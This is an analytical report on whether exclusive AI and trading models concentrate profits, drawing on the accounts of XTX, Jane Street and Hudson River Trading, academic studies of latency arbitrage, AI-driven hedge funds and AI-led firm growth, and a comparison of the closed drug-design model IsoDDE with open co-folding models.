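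Companies under the same owner set these fees among themselves, so the 99% to 1% split in profit reflects the group's internal contracts and does not show how much of the profit came from the models rather than the trading. The combined revenue may count some money twice, once when a trading company earns it and again when that company pays it to the technology company. The combined profit does not double-count, since each fee lowers one company's profit by as much as it raises the other's.

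The technology company reported a 289% return on the net assets it had at the start of the year. The return is so high mainly because the company keeps little money. In 2025 it paid £1.78 billion in dividends to its parent, XTX Holdings, which was more than it earned that year. The return implies opening net assets of well under £1 billion, which would have earned far less in an ordinary investment, so nearly all of the company's profit looks like excess return. However, this comparison leaves out some of the capital that supports the trading, which other companies in the group hold.

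Much of this money goes to very few people. *XTX Markets’ Alex Gerko Earns £682 Million as Profits Jump 54%* (Kirui, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that XTX distributed £1.28 billion for 2024. Founder Alex Gerko, who owns about 75% of the firm, received £682 million. Another £597 million went to 30 quantitative traders, an average of about £20 million each. City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* puts the firm's tax bill for that year at about £580 million, which was a quarter of its pre-tax profit and 0.7% of all UK corporation tax collected.

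XTX reinvests some of its profit in computing. In January 2025 XTX Markets (2025) announced that it would spend more than €1 billion on a data center complex in Kajaani, Finland. The first building has three halls with 22.5 megawatts of power for computers, and XTX planned to finish it in 2026 and then add four more buildings. Joshua Leahy, the chief technology officer, said the firm's need for computing had outgrown what it could lease. XTX will spend the money over several years, and the technology company's dividends for 2025 alone were about twice the announced sum. Those dividends go to the holding company before they go to any person, so some of them may pay for the buildings.

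So XTX, like Medallion, pays out most of what it earns. The technology company's administrative expenses doubled in 2025, from £382 million to £766 million, and its profit margin fell from 61% to 56%. One year of accounts isn't enough to tell whether this is an early sign of the diminishing returns to larger models that the firm expects, or the cost of preparing for further growth.

### Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading

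Three American trading firms earn far more than XTX, but their businesses are more mixed. Jane Street, the largest, took in $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025. That was more than any bank made, including JPMorgan Chase ($35.8 billion), according to the Reuters reporter Sen. Jane Street has 3,500 employees, so it took in about $11 million per employee. Its record two years earlier was $10.6 billion, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024).

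Citadel Securities, billionaire Ken Griffin's trading firm, made $12.2 billion in 2025, up from $9.7 billion in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Hudson River Trading made about $12.3 billion.

All three firms then grew much faster in 2026, as the war in Iran and sharp swings in technology shares unsettled markets. Jane Street had revenue of $16.1 billion and a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter, as Sen reported in May. Hudson River's revenue rose from $6.4 billion in the first quarter to $11.4 billion in the second, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* and *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities' revenue rose from $4.3 billion to $7.3 billion between the same quarters, according to Chowdhry's *Citadel Securities* and Hedgeweek's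 *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

| Firm | Revenue, 2025 ($ billion) | Revenue, Jan–Mar 2026 | Revenue, Apr–Jun 2026 | Net profit, most recent quarter shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 39.6 | 16.1 | – | 10.3 |
| Hudson River Trading | 12.3 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Citadel Securities | 12.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Hudson River made more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and Citadel Securities nearly did.

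In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, more than either of these rivals had taken in during all of 2025. It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the loss to wrong bets on Asian shares and part to an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. When those bets lost value, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell much of its portfolio to Griffin's hedge fund firm, Citadel. Jane Street also owned stakes in AI companies directly.

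The losses therefore seem to have come mainly from positions that Jane Street held for much longer than a few seconds. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote in an internal note that trading over short horizons "seems more profitable than ever". The firm was selling $14.6 billion of bonds at the time, so its partners had good reason to sound confident. But if he was right, the fast models kept earning money while other parts of the firm lost large sums.

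By mid-August, Jane Street's trading revenue for the year had passed $40 billion despite a loss in July. If that total includes the July loss, the firm must have made about $39 billion from April to June and in the first half of August, as much as in all of 2025. If the total excludes the loss, the firm made about $24 billion over the same period. The published reports do not make clear which figure is right, or how much of either came from the rising value of the firm's investments.

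### How much the models earned

All of these firms are at least partly market makers. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same thing at slightly different prices and earns the difference, called the spread. Suppose a firm buys a share at $99.99 and sells it at $100.01, earning two cents. In a turbulent week, the spread might widen to four cents while twice as many people want to trade. The firm's revenue then quadruples, even if its model hasn't improved.

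Revenue rises and falls with volatility. When markets calmed in the second quarter of 2025, Citadel Securities' revenue fell by 8.4%, as McGee reported for Reuters. A year later, in a volatile quarter, it more than tripled. XTX's profits were uneven too. They first passed £1 billion in 2022, according to Chmiel, but Kirui reports that they rose by 54% to about £1.28 billion in 2024, which implies only about £830 million in 2023. This conflicts with Chmiel's statement that they have stayed well above £1 billion since 2022. XTX's models are unlikely to have become worse in 2023, so there was probably less to earn in the market.

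Volatility did not help every firm equally. Virtu Financial is a publicly traded market maker, so it has to publish its results. In the second quarter of 2026, its trading income rose by 31%, but its net profit fell by 3% to $285 million (Chmiel, 2026, *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*). Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled in the same quarter.

Hudson River's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was at most about $2.8 billion. If it had grown by the same 31% as Virtu's trading income, it would have reached about $3.7 billion, which is about $7.7 billion less than the firm made. Better models may account for some of that difference, but Hudson River also had more capital, trades in different markets and has added strategies that hold positions for longer. Virtu may simply have had a poor quarter. Volatility alone therefore probably doesn't explain the boom, but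 we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rest came from forecasting.

Even with complete records, an accountant could not neatly separate a firm's market-making income from its forecasting income. A market maker with poor forecasts keeps selling to people who know that the price is about to rise, and it can easily lose more on these trades than it earns from the spread. Good forecasts let it avoid such trades and offer better prices than its rivals, which brings in more customers. Much of the income from spreads might therefore be due to the forecasting model, although the same model would earn far less in a calm market.

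Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March 2026 and made a profit equal to 37% of that over the next three months. Medallion has averaged 66% a year on about half as much capital. So the amount of capital that trading models can use profitably varies between firms and from year to year. It can rise sharply when prices swing more widely, and when a firm trades in more markets or holds positions for longer.

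Unlike Medallion, the American firms are still adding capital. Hudson River sought another $600 million from lenders, partly to trade more, and Jane Street's bonds will help pay for technology and new strategies. Neither has put all of its new money into very fast trading. Sen reports that strategies with holding periods of several minutes to several days contributed to Jane Street's record first quarter. In theory, a move toward slower trading is expected, because the fastest strategies should reach their capacity limits first. It also exposes the firms to larger losses, because the price of something they hold for days can fall a long way before they sell it.

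Published earnings figures often exclude the costs of computers and borrowing, which matter most here. Bloomberg puts Citadel Securities' 2025 earnings at about $6.5 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Depreciation includes the yearly loss in value of computers the firm owns, and interest is the cost of borrowed capital. A trading firm could therefore double its spending on chips and interest without reducing its EBITDA. Net profit is more informative, but firms disclose it less often.

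Gains on investments are the hardest part of Jane Street's results to separate out. Doherty and colleagues point out that its $39.6 billion in revenue includes increases in the value of its long-term holdings. Some of these holdings are stakes in private companies such as Anthropic, and they produced part of the firm's gains in 2025 and early 2026. A stake in an AI company can also bring influence, but these accounts show only what it adds to revenue. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that the firm made $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, helped by surging valuations of private companies, but doesn't give the amount they contributed. Jane Street's revenue is therefore an upper limit on what its trading systems earned, and the actual amount may be much lower.

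Medallion's returns are strong evidence of forecasting skill, because no ordinary investment risk that Cornell tested explains them, but borrowing inflates the percentages. Judging by XTX's accounts, most of its roughly £1.7 billion profit probably depends on its models, although that figure might have been half as large in a calmer year. Outsiders can only guess about the three American firms.

### Missing firms and unnamed sources

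All these firms are famous because they succeeded. Treating them as typical is survivorship bias, because it leaves out the firms that failed. Suppose 100 firms each spend £50 million building a trading model. Ninety-five lose it all, and five bring in £1 billion each. Those five earned 20 times what they spent, but the 100 firms together spent £5 billion and brought in £5 billion, so on average they made no profit.

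Luck can also look like skill. If 1,000 firms without any skill each have an even chance of making a profit in a given year, about one of them will make a profit ten years in a row. It would take about two billion such firms to produce one with 31 profitable years, so luck doesn't plausibly explain Medallion's record. Luck is a much better explanation for a young firm's three excellent years, especially if all its competitors also did well in those years.

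The bias matters less for a study of concentration than for someone deciding whether to start a trading firm. Gerko's £682 million would be just as large if a hundred of his rivals had gone bankrupt. But the failures do affect how much the exclusive tool seems to be worth, and nobody has a full count of them. Whyte mentions quantitative funds that tried and failed to match Medallion but does not say how many there were.

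The sources of the figures also differ in quality. XTX files accounts with the UK's company register, and Virtu reports to its shareholders. Most of the numbers for the other three firms come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, or from documents for lenders. The Star notes that such firms' results often become public when they want to borrow. The figures can still be accurate, and news of Jane Street's July loss came out the same way. But outsiders usually get a revenue total without the notes that would explain it, and firms may include different things in that total.

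Profits also do not show who lost the money. Some of a trading firm's income is payment for a service, such as buying from people who want to sell at once. Some comes from investors who would have received a better price if the firm had known less. CFA Institute's reviewer faults Zuckerman's book for never explaining what purpose a business like Renaissance serves. A reader could not learn this from Renaissance's accounts either, because both kinds of income appear in them as trading revenue.

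No outsider has tested the models either. A fair test would be relatively simple to design. A firm could lodge encrypted forecasts with an auditor before the market moved and decrypt them a month later. The auditor could then score them against actual prices and skilled traders' forecasts. The firms have little reason to agree, since even old forecasts might help a rival work out the method.

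## What statistical studies across many firms show

Studies of many firms include the unsuccessful ones that accounts of famous trading firms leave out, and some use data on individual trades. However, few have data showing which firms own an exclusive AI model. Most rely on proxies, such as superior speed, an unpublished trading signal or a staff of AI specialists.

### Races that last millionths of a second

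Latency arbitrage, the race to trade at an outdated price, is the easiest of these advantages to observe. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago. The share is now worth £10.02. Three fast firms send orders to buy at £10.00, and the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first normally wins.

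Ordinary market records show only that one firm bought at £10.00. They omit the other two buyers and the market maker because their messages changed nothing. But the exchange has to notify each of them that its order expired or its cancellation came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used these failure messages to identify the losers of each race as well as the winner. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained the data from the London Stock Exchange. They cover 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, sent over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

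They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the messages arrived at practically the same time. This meant that the second message arrived too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and even the fastest firms needed another 29 to react to the result. Participants whose messages arrived closer together than that were probably reacting to the same earlier news.

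By this definition, shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a typical share's day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. The average prize was about £2. In roughly 20% of races, the winning trade was showing a loss a second later. The winners' odds were still far better than the 50.75% success rate attributed to Medallion, because a racer reacts to something that has already happened, while Medallion has to forecast.

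Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were largely racing one another. The most successful firm won 21%, the next two won 18% and 15%, and three more won about 9% each. Treating races won as market share gives a Herfindahl index of a little under 1,300, which counts as only moderately concentrated by US standards.

In theory, a small but reliable lead can win nearly all such races, but none of the six firms had one. They were so evenly matched that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, and won only because of random delays in the exchange's computers. The gap between these six and all other firms was much larger. The six took about 80% of what was traded in races but supplied only 42% of it, so on balance they profited from slower firms.

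The prizes add up to about £60 million a year in UK shares. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from the London results to share trading worldwide and estimated about $5 billion for 2018 and about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic unsettled markets. These estimates assume that other exchanges work much like London's, and they exclude currencies, bonds, futures and options. The results also depend on how close together two messages must arrive to count as part of the same race.

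| Longest gap allowed | Races a day in each of the 100 largest companies | Share of trading volume, all 350 companies (%) | Estimated fall in trading costs without races (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10 | 7 |
| About 200 microseconds (main estimate) | 537 | 21 | 17 |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35 | 28 |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 44 | 42 |

Over this range, the worldwide total for 2018 is between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. Even the higher figure, which all the racing firms would have shared, is about a fifth of what Jane Street alone took in during 2025. The years differ, and Jane Street trades much more than shares, but racing in shares still looks too small to explain most of what the largest trading firms earn.

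### Trading in batches

The races exist partly because exchanges accept orders at any instant and handle them one by one, so someone wins even if several firms see the same news at the same moment and have identical equipment. In 2015 Budish and the economists Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges instead hold frequent auctions, collecting orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then filling them together at a single price.

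In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its £10.00 offer. If it didn't, the three buyers would have to outbid one another until the price reached about £10.02, and arriving first would gain them nothing. A firm with a 50-microsecond lead would benefit only when news broke in the last 50 microseconds before an auction, which are 1/2,000 of a tenth of a second.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Market makers charge everyone a slightly wider spread to cover their losses to racers. The estimate compares the racers' profits with the spread that investors pay outside races, and it assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving. If competition between them is weak, they might keep some of it.

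Opponents can reply that the problem is too small to justify rebuilding a market. A lobbyist for fast trading firms called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", and the London study puts the cost at only about 42 pence per £10,000 traded. According to the study, ordinary savers need not worry about this cost, but it is a meaningful expense for large investors.

Auctions would also make some useful trades harder. A firm that buys shares on one exchange and sells a matching contract on another wants both trades to happen at once. In a batch market, it would have to wait for the first trade, which might go through at an unexpected price or not at all. An exchange that switched alone could lose such customers to rivals that still trade continuously. If several exchanges switched but held their auctions at slightly different times, firms could race from one auction to the next.

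Exchanges profit from selling fast connections, and the winning firms profit from using them, so both have reason to resist change. When the London study came out, regulators had not agreed whether to intervene.

Batch auctions would affect a forecasting firm like XTX Markets much less. They remove the profit from reacting first to public news, but a firm that predicts something its rivals miss can still profit from it in an auction.

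### How speed affects profits

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 fast trading firms in Sweden from 2010 to 2014. It used records from the Swedish financial regulator that identified the firms behind each trade in 25 large companies' shares.

The records did not include the firms' reaction times, so Baron and colleagues inferred them from pairs of trades. When someone accepts a price that a firm has been offering, the firm learns something about demand and may respond with a trade of its own. The time between those two trades is an estimate of how fast the firm can react. As a measure of each firm's top speed, they used the time that only 0.1% of its responses beat. For the fastest firm, this time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

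A firm's speed rank predicted its revenue better than its speed in microseconds did. Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day from these shares, while the fastest firm earned about 51,000 (roughly $6,500). The fastest firm's extra revenue came from reaching more of the opportunities, and it did not clearly earn more per krona traded.

Fast firms may also have better staff or better strategies, which could explain their revenue. Baron and colleagues therefore studied 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept computers beside its own. Three firms rose in the speed ranking after these upgrades and four fell. The three that rose improved more in revenue, trading volume and returns, including risk-adjusted returns. The difference in revenue per krona traded was not statistically significant.

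Baron and colleagues call this result suggestive because it rests on seven firms. The firms also chose whether to buy the upgrade. A firm already planning to expand would have had more reason to buy it, and its revenue might have risen anyway.

Revenue remained concentrated despite competition. New firms entered and the leaders became much faster, but the Herfindahl index for revenue stayed between about 2,750 and 3,540, with no clear trend. These figures somewhat overstate concentration because they average daily indexes, and a different firm can have a lucky day each time. Firms that earned more than their rivals in one month usually did so again in the next, so luck does not explain the ranking. The 16 firms' combined revenue rose slightly over the five years.

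In its first month of trading a share, a firm was about 44 milliseconds slower than established firms, a very large gap when microseconds decide who wins. It also earned less, and on any given day it was 1.4 percentage points more likely to stop trading that share for good. Over a month of trading, that adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving.

Public filings from five high-speed trading firms suggest that they spent only part of what they stood to win on trying to beat their rivals. In theory, two equally matched firms could spend almost all of it. Between 27% and 65% of the five firms' trading revenue remained after trading costs, and fixed costs such as data and equipment were a fairly small part of the total. The published breakdown doesn't list salaries separately, so the owners may have kept less than these margins suggest.

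The cost to other investors was small. The fast firms' revenue was 0.11 to 0.43 kronor for every 10,000 kronor that everyone else traded. A few firms can therefore dominate a competition for years while taking very little from each person they trade with.

### What secrecy is worth

A trading firm that wins by being faster may keep its lead even when its rivals know how it does it. A forecasting method is more vulnerable, because rivals who learn it can trade on the same predictions. Academic journals provide a rough measure of how much value a method loses this way, since researchers regularly publish signals that would have helped investors choose shares.

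McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 such signals, including a company's size and its recent share-price gains. For most signals, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that scored best and betting against the fifth that scored worst. They compared returns over three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the time between the end of those years and publication, which averaged nearly five years, and the time after publication, which averaged 13 years.

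In the original data, the average signal earned 0.58% a month. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Part of the first drop is probably luck, because a researcher who tests hundreds of signals will find some that worked by chance. A few traders may also have seen early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the additional drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signal from the published article, and they consider this a minimum.

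For every $100 that trading on a signal seemed to earn in the original data, about $74 remained outside that data before publication and $42 after it. Publication removed about 43% of the return that remained before it. The rest lasted longer than one might expect, since investors had known about the signals for an average of 13 years.

A sole owner would lose more than 43% of its profit, because it would earn less on each dollar and could also invest less money.

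Returns also fell more for signals that had looked most profitable, and for those that needed only price and trading data, which firms like XTX mainly use to train their models. They fell less for signals in shares that were costly or risky to trade. A signal that works in heavily traded shares would therefore probably lose more of its returns than average if it leaked.

Published signals are a biased sample, however. Someone who discovers a signal worth billions has a good reason to start a fund instead of writing an article, so the most valuable signals may never be published. Published signals are also simple. An investor can compute a company's size from public data in seconds, but a rival with a full description of XTX's models would still need the computers, the data and people who could make the models work. Publishing the method behind a large AI model might therefore cost its owner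 less than publishing a simple signal, though a leak of the trained model might cost much more.

### Funds that trade with AI

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, come closer to measuring exclusive AI models. They studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trades.

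*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a paper it circulates, describes a study of 7,896 US hedge funds. Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat the others by about half a percentage point a month, or roughly six points a year. Since then, the difference has been too small to distinguish from zero. Even funds that adopted AI early, and so had more experience with it, lost their lead.

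AI-driven funds also beat other funds from the same management company, by about 0.35 percentage points a month. The AI strategies themselves probably earned more for a time. Better-run companies may be more likely to adopt AI, but that would not explain a difference between funds under the same management.

The reason the lead disappeared is less clear. If AI funds had all discovered the same signals, their returns should have started to move together. NBER reports that they moved together less than other funds' returns did, with an average correlation of 0.02 against 0.12. But an earlier draft, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI funds' returns moved together more. Because the result reversed within a year, it can't settle whether imitation eliminated the lead.

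The study may also miss the best models. The AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024, slightly more than the $10 billion usually attributed to Medallion alone. Funds describe their strategies to commercial databases largely to attract outside investors, which neither Medallion nor a firm trading its own money needs. The results therefore reflect AI strategies offered to outsiders. Strategies that owners kept for themselves could have lasted longer, as Medallion's did.

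### When everyone can buy the same tool

Anyone can use ChatGPT, a generative AI tool that produces text and other content, so its spread shows who gains when a tool is not exclusive. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined how hedge fund companies use generative AI, though few of them disclose what software they use.

Researchers had ChatGPT read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and produce 14 scores for each company, on topics such as earnings and hiring plans. They measured how well ordinary financial data explained the shares that each hedge fund company bought and sold in a quarter, then how much adding ChatGPT's scores improved the explanation. They assumed that hedge fund companies with larger improvements relied more on generative AI.

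By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. Companies at the 75th percentile of reliance on it had annual risk-adjusted returns two to four percentage points higher than those at the 25th.

The gains were uneven, even though the tool was public. Large, old and active hedge fund companies benefited, while small, young and less active ones saw no significant gain. Mutual funds and other investment companies had mixed results. The same increase in reliance on the tool was associated with about five times as much extra return at hedge fund companies that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release as at hedge funds in general. A company may therefore profit from a public tool if it has staff or data that its rivals lack.

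The measure is indirect, so a company would also count as relying on generative AI if its human analysts had read the same transcripts and reached the same conclusions. The 2022 figure seems high, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, although programmers had access to a version of the underlying model from March. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, conference slides commenting on the study, Goyal (2025) called measurement the biggest challenge but considered the method clever and apparently reasonable. To support the method, Sheng and colleagues surveyed 45 hedge funds, whose answers showed a similar rise in use.

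The estimated gain has also changed between drafts. It was 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points in the version that Sheng and colleagues presented in May 2025, and 3 to 5 in the version described on HKU Business School's seminar page, *Generative AI and Asset Management*. The second version also used ChatGPT outages as a test, because an outage should weaken a fund's advantage if it depends on ChatGPT but not if it comes from good managers.

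This advantage also seems to be fading. In 2022, spreads were wider on shares that AI-reliant hedge funds traded heavily, as would be expected if market makers feared losing money to better-informed customers. By 2024, when most hedge funds were using generative AI, that effect had disappeared. The AI-driven funds that Chen and colleagues studied also had an early lead that later vanished, so the two studies may cover different stages of the same process.

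Statistical studies across many firms do not settle whether large investors gain more from AI. SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages in the Asset Management* (2025), a university article about research on machine learning in mutual funds, reports a stronger effect at relatively small funds. Hu, one of the researchers, stressed that large funds may be using AI too.

The capacity limit affects large funds most, which could explain why small funds did better, though large hedge fund companies may have enough data and specialist staff to make up for the limit. But the studies also cover different kinds of fund and AI, and either difference could explain the results.

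### AI and company size outside finance

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied US listed companies in many industries from 2010 to 2018. Most commercial AI at the time was narrow, built for tasks such as recognizing images or predicting what customers would buy.

Companies rarely report how much they spend on AI, so Babina and colleagues counted the people who work on it. They used 180 million job advertisements to find out which skills go with AI work, then looked for those skills in a database of 535 million people's job histories. The share of AI jobs grew more than sevenfold over the period studied.

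Companies that increased their share of AI workers more also grew more. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, went with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. These companies also obtained more trademarks and patents on new products. Sales per worker did not rise, so AI seems to have helped companies sell more kinds of products without making their existing work more efficient.

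The link between AI and growth was much stronger at companies that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Both results fit the data loop, which favors companies that already have more data. Total sales in those industries also rose, so the leaders did not grow only by taking business from other listed companies. They may have taken some from unlisted companies, which the study does not cover.

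A correlation between AI and growth does not show which caused the other. Suppose a toy maker has a hit product and its sales double. It uses some of the money to hire 50 engineers, ten of whom specialize in AI. A competitor with flat sales hires nobody. Comparing the two companies would link AI hiring with growth, even though AI caused none of the growth. This concern is realistic because AI hiring grew most at companies that already were large or had plenty of cash.

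Babina and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They first checked the timing. Companies that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. This makes the toy company's story less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an executive who expects a new product to succeed might hire AI staff well before sales rise.

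Their second test used companies' recruiting ties to universities. Before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI staff, some companies happened to recruit from universities that were strong in AI research. From 2012 to 2018, the share of those universities' graduates who went into AI jobs roughly tripled, to about 1.5%, while at other universities it stayed below 0.5%. Companies with ties to the AI-strong universities could therefore hire AI specialists more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their growth at the time. The additional AI hiring that these ties predicted was also associated with faster growth.

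This is better evidence that AI caused some of the growth, though the same connections could have brought a company other advantages, such as better managers. Babina and colleagues found that the universities' general strength in computer science and overall rankings did not explain the result.

The link with industry concentration is harder to interpret. Large companies can afford more AI staff, so an industry that is becoming concentrated for other reasons, such as mergers, may also hire more of them. Babina and colleagues describe a loop in which large companies invest more in AI and then grow larger. If they are right, part of the correlation arises because larger companies invest more in AI.

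Job histories also can't show whether a company's AI tools are exclusive or better than a human expert. A company that hires 20 specialists to adapt free software looks the same in the data as one that hires 20 to build a secret model. So the study supports the view that AI helped large companies grow, but it can't show how much of that growth came from keeping the tools from others.

A more direct test would be to give a powerful tool to some randomly chosen researchers before others and compare their results. A much-cited 2024 paper appeared to report such a test in a materials laboratory, but MIT, where its author had been a student, has disowned the paper, so it is no use as evidence.

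## Drug design: a closed system and the open models that followed

An exclusive tool's lead over its rivals is easier to see in drug design than in studies of many firms, because outside groups build open versions of the leading models and score them on public tests. The leading models, called co-folding models, predict the joint 3D structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. The most advanced is probably IsoDDE, a closed system that Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026.

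Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Aspirin, for example, blocks an enzyme that helps cause pain and inflammation. Chemists designing a drug want to know where on the protein it will attach and in what orientation. Finding this out in a laboratory can take months and sometimes fails.

### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids. The user of a co-folding model enters the sequence of that chain and the chemical structure of the other molecule. The software usually adds the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch when the protein folds.

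*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes two stages that the leading models share. In the first, a large network fills in a table with one entry for every pair of units, which are typically amino acids in the protein and atoms in the drug. A protein of 400 amino acids and a drug of 30 atoms make 430 units, so the table has 184,900 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two units relate, such as how close they are likely to be. The network revises the table several times, checking the pairs against one another. For example, if A lies next to B and B lies next to C, then A and C can't be far apart.

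A smaller network then places the atoms, starting from random positions and shifting them step by step until the arrangement fits the table. A different random start gives a slightly different structure, so users generate several and normally keep the one the model scores as most likely to be right.

Chemists use these models after biologists have chosen a protein to target. They look for molecules that bind to it, traditionally by testing a large library of compounds, and then spend years adjusting the best ones to make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb. A predicted structure shows which part of a molecule fits badly and might be worth changing. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and it doesn't directly give the binding strength, or affinity. Affinity matters because patients usually have to take larger doses of a drug that binds weakly.

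A typical library holds 100,000 to a billion compounds, while chemists estimate that around 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules are possible. Isomorphic says its engine can search that space in days, where older methods took years, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's first five years. The engine proposes some molecules, predicts their properties, and uses the results to propose better ones, since it can't examine all 10⁶⁰ one by one.

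### From AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE

Access to these models has narrowed as they have become more useful to drug companies. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of individual proteins, and Google DeepMind released both its code and a free database of predictions. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic introduced in May 2024, could also predict how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. At first scientists could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day. DeepMind released the code that November, but not for commercial use. Isomorphic has not released the code for IsoDDE or a public website for using it.

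Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that its IsoDDE system greatly outperformed AlphaFold 3. Runs N' Poses, a public test, measures how well a model places drug-like molecules in proteins and groups the cases by how closely they resemble the model's training data. On the cases least like the training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Another test used antibodies, the immune proteins on which many modern drugs are based. On 334 unfamiliar structures of antibodies attached to their targets, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

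The company also reported that IsoDDE predicted binding strength better than every other AI model on three public tests, and that it could even outperform free-energy perturbation, a method that simulates the physics of binding. That method needs a good starting structure, expert setup and many hours of computing for each prediction (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, *STORM*, 2026).

IsoDDE can also look for pockets, the hollows in a protein where a drug might bind. For 15 years researchers knew of one main pocket in a protein called cereblon. A laboratory study published in 2026 found a second, which stays closed until a molecule binds there. Given only cereblon's sequence, IsoDDE located both. The result is impressive, but the company chose the example and already knew where both pockets were. The evidence would be stronger if IsoDDE predicted an unknown pocket and a laboratory then confirmed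 it.

Outside scientists were impressed, but frustrated by how little Isomorphic disclosed. In a Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, AlQuraishi said that accurate predictions for molecules very unlike the training data suggested the company had done "something pretty novel". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the models were "profoundly different" from other groups' but that the company had no plans to reveal how they work. He attributed the results to computing power, data and algorithms, which are behind almost every advance in machine learning. He also said that Isomorphic uses other versions of IsoDDE, some with different data for work with partners. The published scores therefore don't show exactly how good its working tools are.

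### How quickly open models caught up

In November 2024, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, the first widely used open model in the style of AlphaFold 3. The imitation lag was six months if the two models were about equal, but Boltz-1 was probably worse on antibodies. In separate tests on a collection of newly published antibody structures, AlphaFold 3 predicted about 48% acceptably and Boltz-1 predicted 25%. Different groups ran these tests, but differences in settings alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

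In July 2026, five months after IsoDDE, a group at Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, which anyone can download and use commercially. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it on three collections of antibody structures and found success rates of 51.0%, 70.0% and 66.4%. The last figure is for the newest structures, on which the best competing open models reached about 51%. Hua and colleagues describe this accuracy as "IsoDDE-level".

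Their own results don't fully support that description. In their plot of antibody accuracy against training scale, OpenDDE did best of the models they compared but still fell short of the line marking IsoDDE's accuracy. They write that OpenDDE is "narrowing the gap" and expect further gains from larger models to come more slowly.

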